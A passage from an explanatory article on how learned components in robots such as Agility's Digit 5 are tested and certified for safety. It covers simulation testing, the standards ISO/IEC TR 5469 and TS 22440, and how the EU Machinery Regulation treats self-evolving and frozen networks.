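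Simulation is also fast. A thousand simulated arms running at ten times real speed would log 3 million hours in less than two weeks. If no failures occurred, the test would bound the failure rate among simulated workers, but it wouldn't show whether real workers move or look the same. For example, if the simulated people never crouch, the test provides no evidence about how the controller responds to someone crouching.

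Simulation is therefore better for finding failures than for certifying that they are rare. An engineer can vary the light, posture and timing in simulation until the arm makes a mistake, then repeat that case in a physical test with a dummy. The engineer can also use the physical tests to check the simulator. If it predicts a final gap of 0.45 m in a run where the camera measured 0.35 m, it overestimates the gap by 10 cm for that kind of encounter.

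NVIDIA combines simulation with real hardware to test its camera-based safety system. A simulator generates synthetic camera streams, and action signals feed back into the real system. These tests can show how the hardware responds when a lamp fails or steam covers a lens, without putting anyone near a forklift, but they cover only the faults that someone thought to simulate.

### What the standards say about learned safety functions

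A builder combines this evidence in a safety case, a documented argument that the robot is safe enough for a particular job. Functional safety standards offer little help with the robot's learned parts. According to a project proposal listed by BSI, the British standards body, these standards do not comprehensively cover safety-critical AI, which makes the technology hard for industries to adopt.

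The main published guidance is a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It distinguishes three uses of AI, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024):

- AI can be part of the safety function. NVIDIA's wall cameras are an example, because a neural network helps decide whether to mute a forklift's sensors.
- Safety functions without AI can guard equipment that AI controls, as when a scanner and relay stop the packing arm regardless of its VLA.
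- Engineers can use AI to design and develop a safety function. A trained opponent that searches for gaps in a safety filter would probably count.

A builder needs very different evidence for these uses. If the scanner and relay guard the arm, the VLA's error rate affects how often they must act, but their failure rate can still be calculated from the failure rates of their parts. If a network decides whether to stop, its misses count as failures of the safety function.

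TR 5469 describes risks and methods but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set them. The scope of Part 1, given in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, covers the same three uses and adds the use of AI to verify safety functions. Under that scope, builders should apply Part 1 together with the existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists Part 3, a collection of examples, as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. NVIDIA, which leads work on the specification, still calls it "upcoming". For now, a builder who wants to use a learned component inside a safety function has to agree with an assessor on what evidence is enough.

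### The EU Machinery Regulation and frozen networks

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the EU's Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) points out that changes to the AI Act's timetable don't postpone that date.

Part A of the Regulation's Annex I lists products that an independent body must assess before sale. These include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. Machinery with such systems built in is also listed, but the assessment covers only those systems. A VLA that only packs cartons isn't on the list, no matter how it learns, as long as the builder doesn't rely on it to protect anyone.

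Annex III also requires control systems with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and to let people correct the machine at all times. Where software ensures a safety function, the machine must also be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. The first two requirements could apply to a packing VLA that learns on the job, even if it has no safety function.

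Most networks on robots today are frozen, meaning that their parameters no longer change after training. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", but on the ordinary meaning of the words, a frozen person detector probably doesn't have it, even though it was once trained, because it always gives the same output for the same image.

The opposing argument is that the reasons for outside assessment also apply to a frozen network, which is just as opaque as one that keeps learning and whose behaviour depends just as much on its training data. Under a narrow reading of the entry, a manufacturer may be able to assess its own frozen detector, although no one can inspect how the detector reaches its decisions. One real difference, though, is that a frozen network stays the same as the one engineers tested.

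Some designs fall in between. A detector may be frozen while the system recalculates its safety margin every night from the day's prediction errors. A manufacturer may also collect data from its fleet, retrain the network and install the result automatically each month. No robot then changes its own parameters, but the fleet's behaviour evolves without anyone deciding on each change. Builders of such systems should plan for outside assessment. Builders of a frozen detector that can switch off another protection would be wise to seek it too, even if the law doesn't require it.

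A robot outside Part A must still meet the rest of the Regulation. Manufacturers of fixed arms can use the harmonised standard ISO 10218 to show compliance, but humanoids have no equivalent yet. Le Fil Robotique summarises a guide that reviewed five ISO texts relevant to humanoid and legged robots and found that none had been published. A manufacturer can still demonstrate compliance without a harmonised standard, but has to show directly how the robot meets each requirement.

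### Where the assessment of Digit stands

Digit 5 is a useful test case because Agility wants it to detect people and yield to them without a fence separating them. Agility is building NVIDIA's safety computer and software into its own human detection system. It has joined NVIDIA's inspection lab, which checks Digit's safety-related software, AI components and cybersecurity against IEC 61508 (the general functional safety standard), ISO 13849 and ISO/IEC TR 5469.

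The lab inspects how a robot maker has integrated NVIDIA's components, some of which outside bodies have already assessed, and issues an inspection certificate. The maker then takes it to a company such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, which decides on the complete system in what NVIDIA calls "final third-party certification". Reusing earlier assessments can save a lot of work. But NVIDIA sells the computer, runs the lab that inspects its use and leads work on the relevant AI specification, so the outside certifier's judgement matters a great deal.

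In March 2026, Agility said it was on track to deliver the first cooperatively safe humanoid that year. It unveiled Digit 5 in September, but MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) reported on 11 November that cooperative safety was still a development objective. Agility aims for general availability at the end of 2027. Its human detection therefore has yet to be certified.

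Digit has passed a field evaluation by a nationally recognised testing laboratory, a type of body that US regulators accept for product safety tests. Its maker, Agility Robotics, notes in *Beyond the Hype* that such evaluations are site-specific, so an approval for one site can't show that Digit 5 will detect people at another.

Operating hours from existing robots will not settle whether a new model yields properly to people. GXO plans to start at two more sites in early 2027 with Digit 4 and change to Digit 5 later, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. Digit 4's record may provide some evidence about motors or software that both models share, but Digit 5 starts with almost no record of yielding to people.

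Digit has an independent onboard safety controller that can intervene without a cloud connection, while separate software manages the fleet. This separation limits how many components the certifier has to trust. But if the controller relies on the learned detector to identify nearby people, the certifier still has to trust that detector.

### Should learned components be part of the safety function?

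The main argument for keeping learned detectors out of the safety function is that they are harder to verify. With a scanner and relay, engineers can calculate how often the hardware fails, inspect the scanner's blind spots on a drawing, and retrain the VLA without collecting the safety evidence again. A learned detector inside the safety function has to be tested in an enormous number of representative encounters, and may have to be retested after each update. COVR treats predictions of human movement similarly. They should make the robot smoother and more efficient, but the distance rule should already work without them.

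NVIDIA, by contrast, argues that safety systems built for structured environments no longer work when robots leave their cages. It has an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, but the problem is real. A scanner near the floor can't locate a hand in a box. A humanoid's danger zone moves with it, so there is no fixed line at which to put a light curtain.

The SARA shield's own calculations contain no learning, but it needs the positions of the worker's hands, and outside a laboratory these will probably come from a learned tracker. Excluding every learned component would then mean giving up the extra work that the shield allows near people.

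Both sides can agree on a detector that only adds caution. It needs no performance level as long as the builder doesn't rely on it when calculating the remaining risk.

The disagreement is about whether a network should be allowed to raise the arm's speed limit. If the tracker reports that a hand is clear of the rim, the packing arm may move at 0.68 m/s instead of 0.15 m/s. If the tracker is wrong and the arm traps the hand, the peak force could reach about 645 N, more than four times the 140 N limit. A tracker that can raise the speed limit is part of the safety function and should have to meet the same failure limit as the scanner.

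Until a learned component has been shown to yield reliably, builders should give it only permissions whose misuse another layer can catch. For example, a learned detector could let a packing arm keep its full speed when a trolley enters the scanner's outer warning field. The scanner would still stop the arm for anything inside the protective field, which the builder would make large enough for a stop from full speed. If the detector mistook a worker for a trolley, the arm would stop abruptly instead of slowing down first, but it would still stop before the worker reached it.
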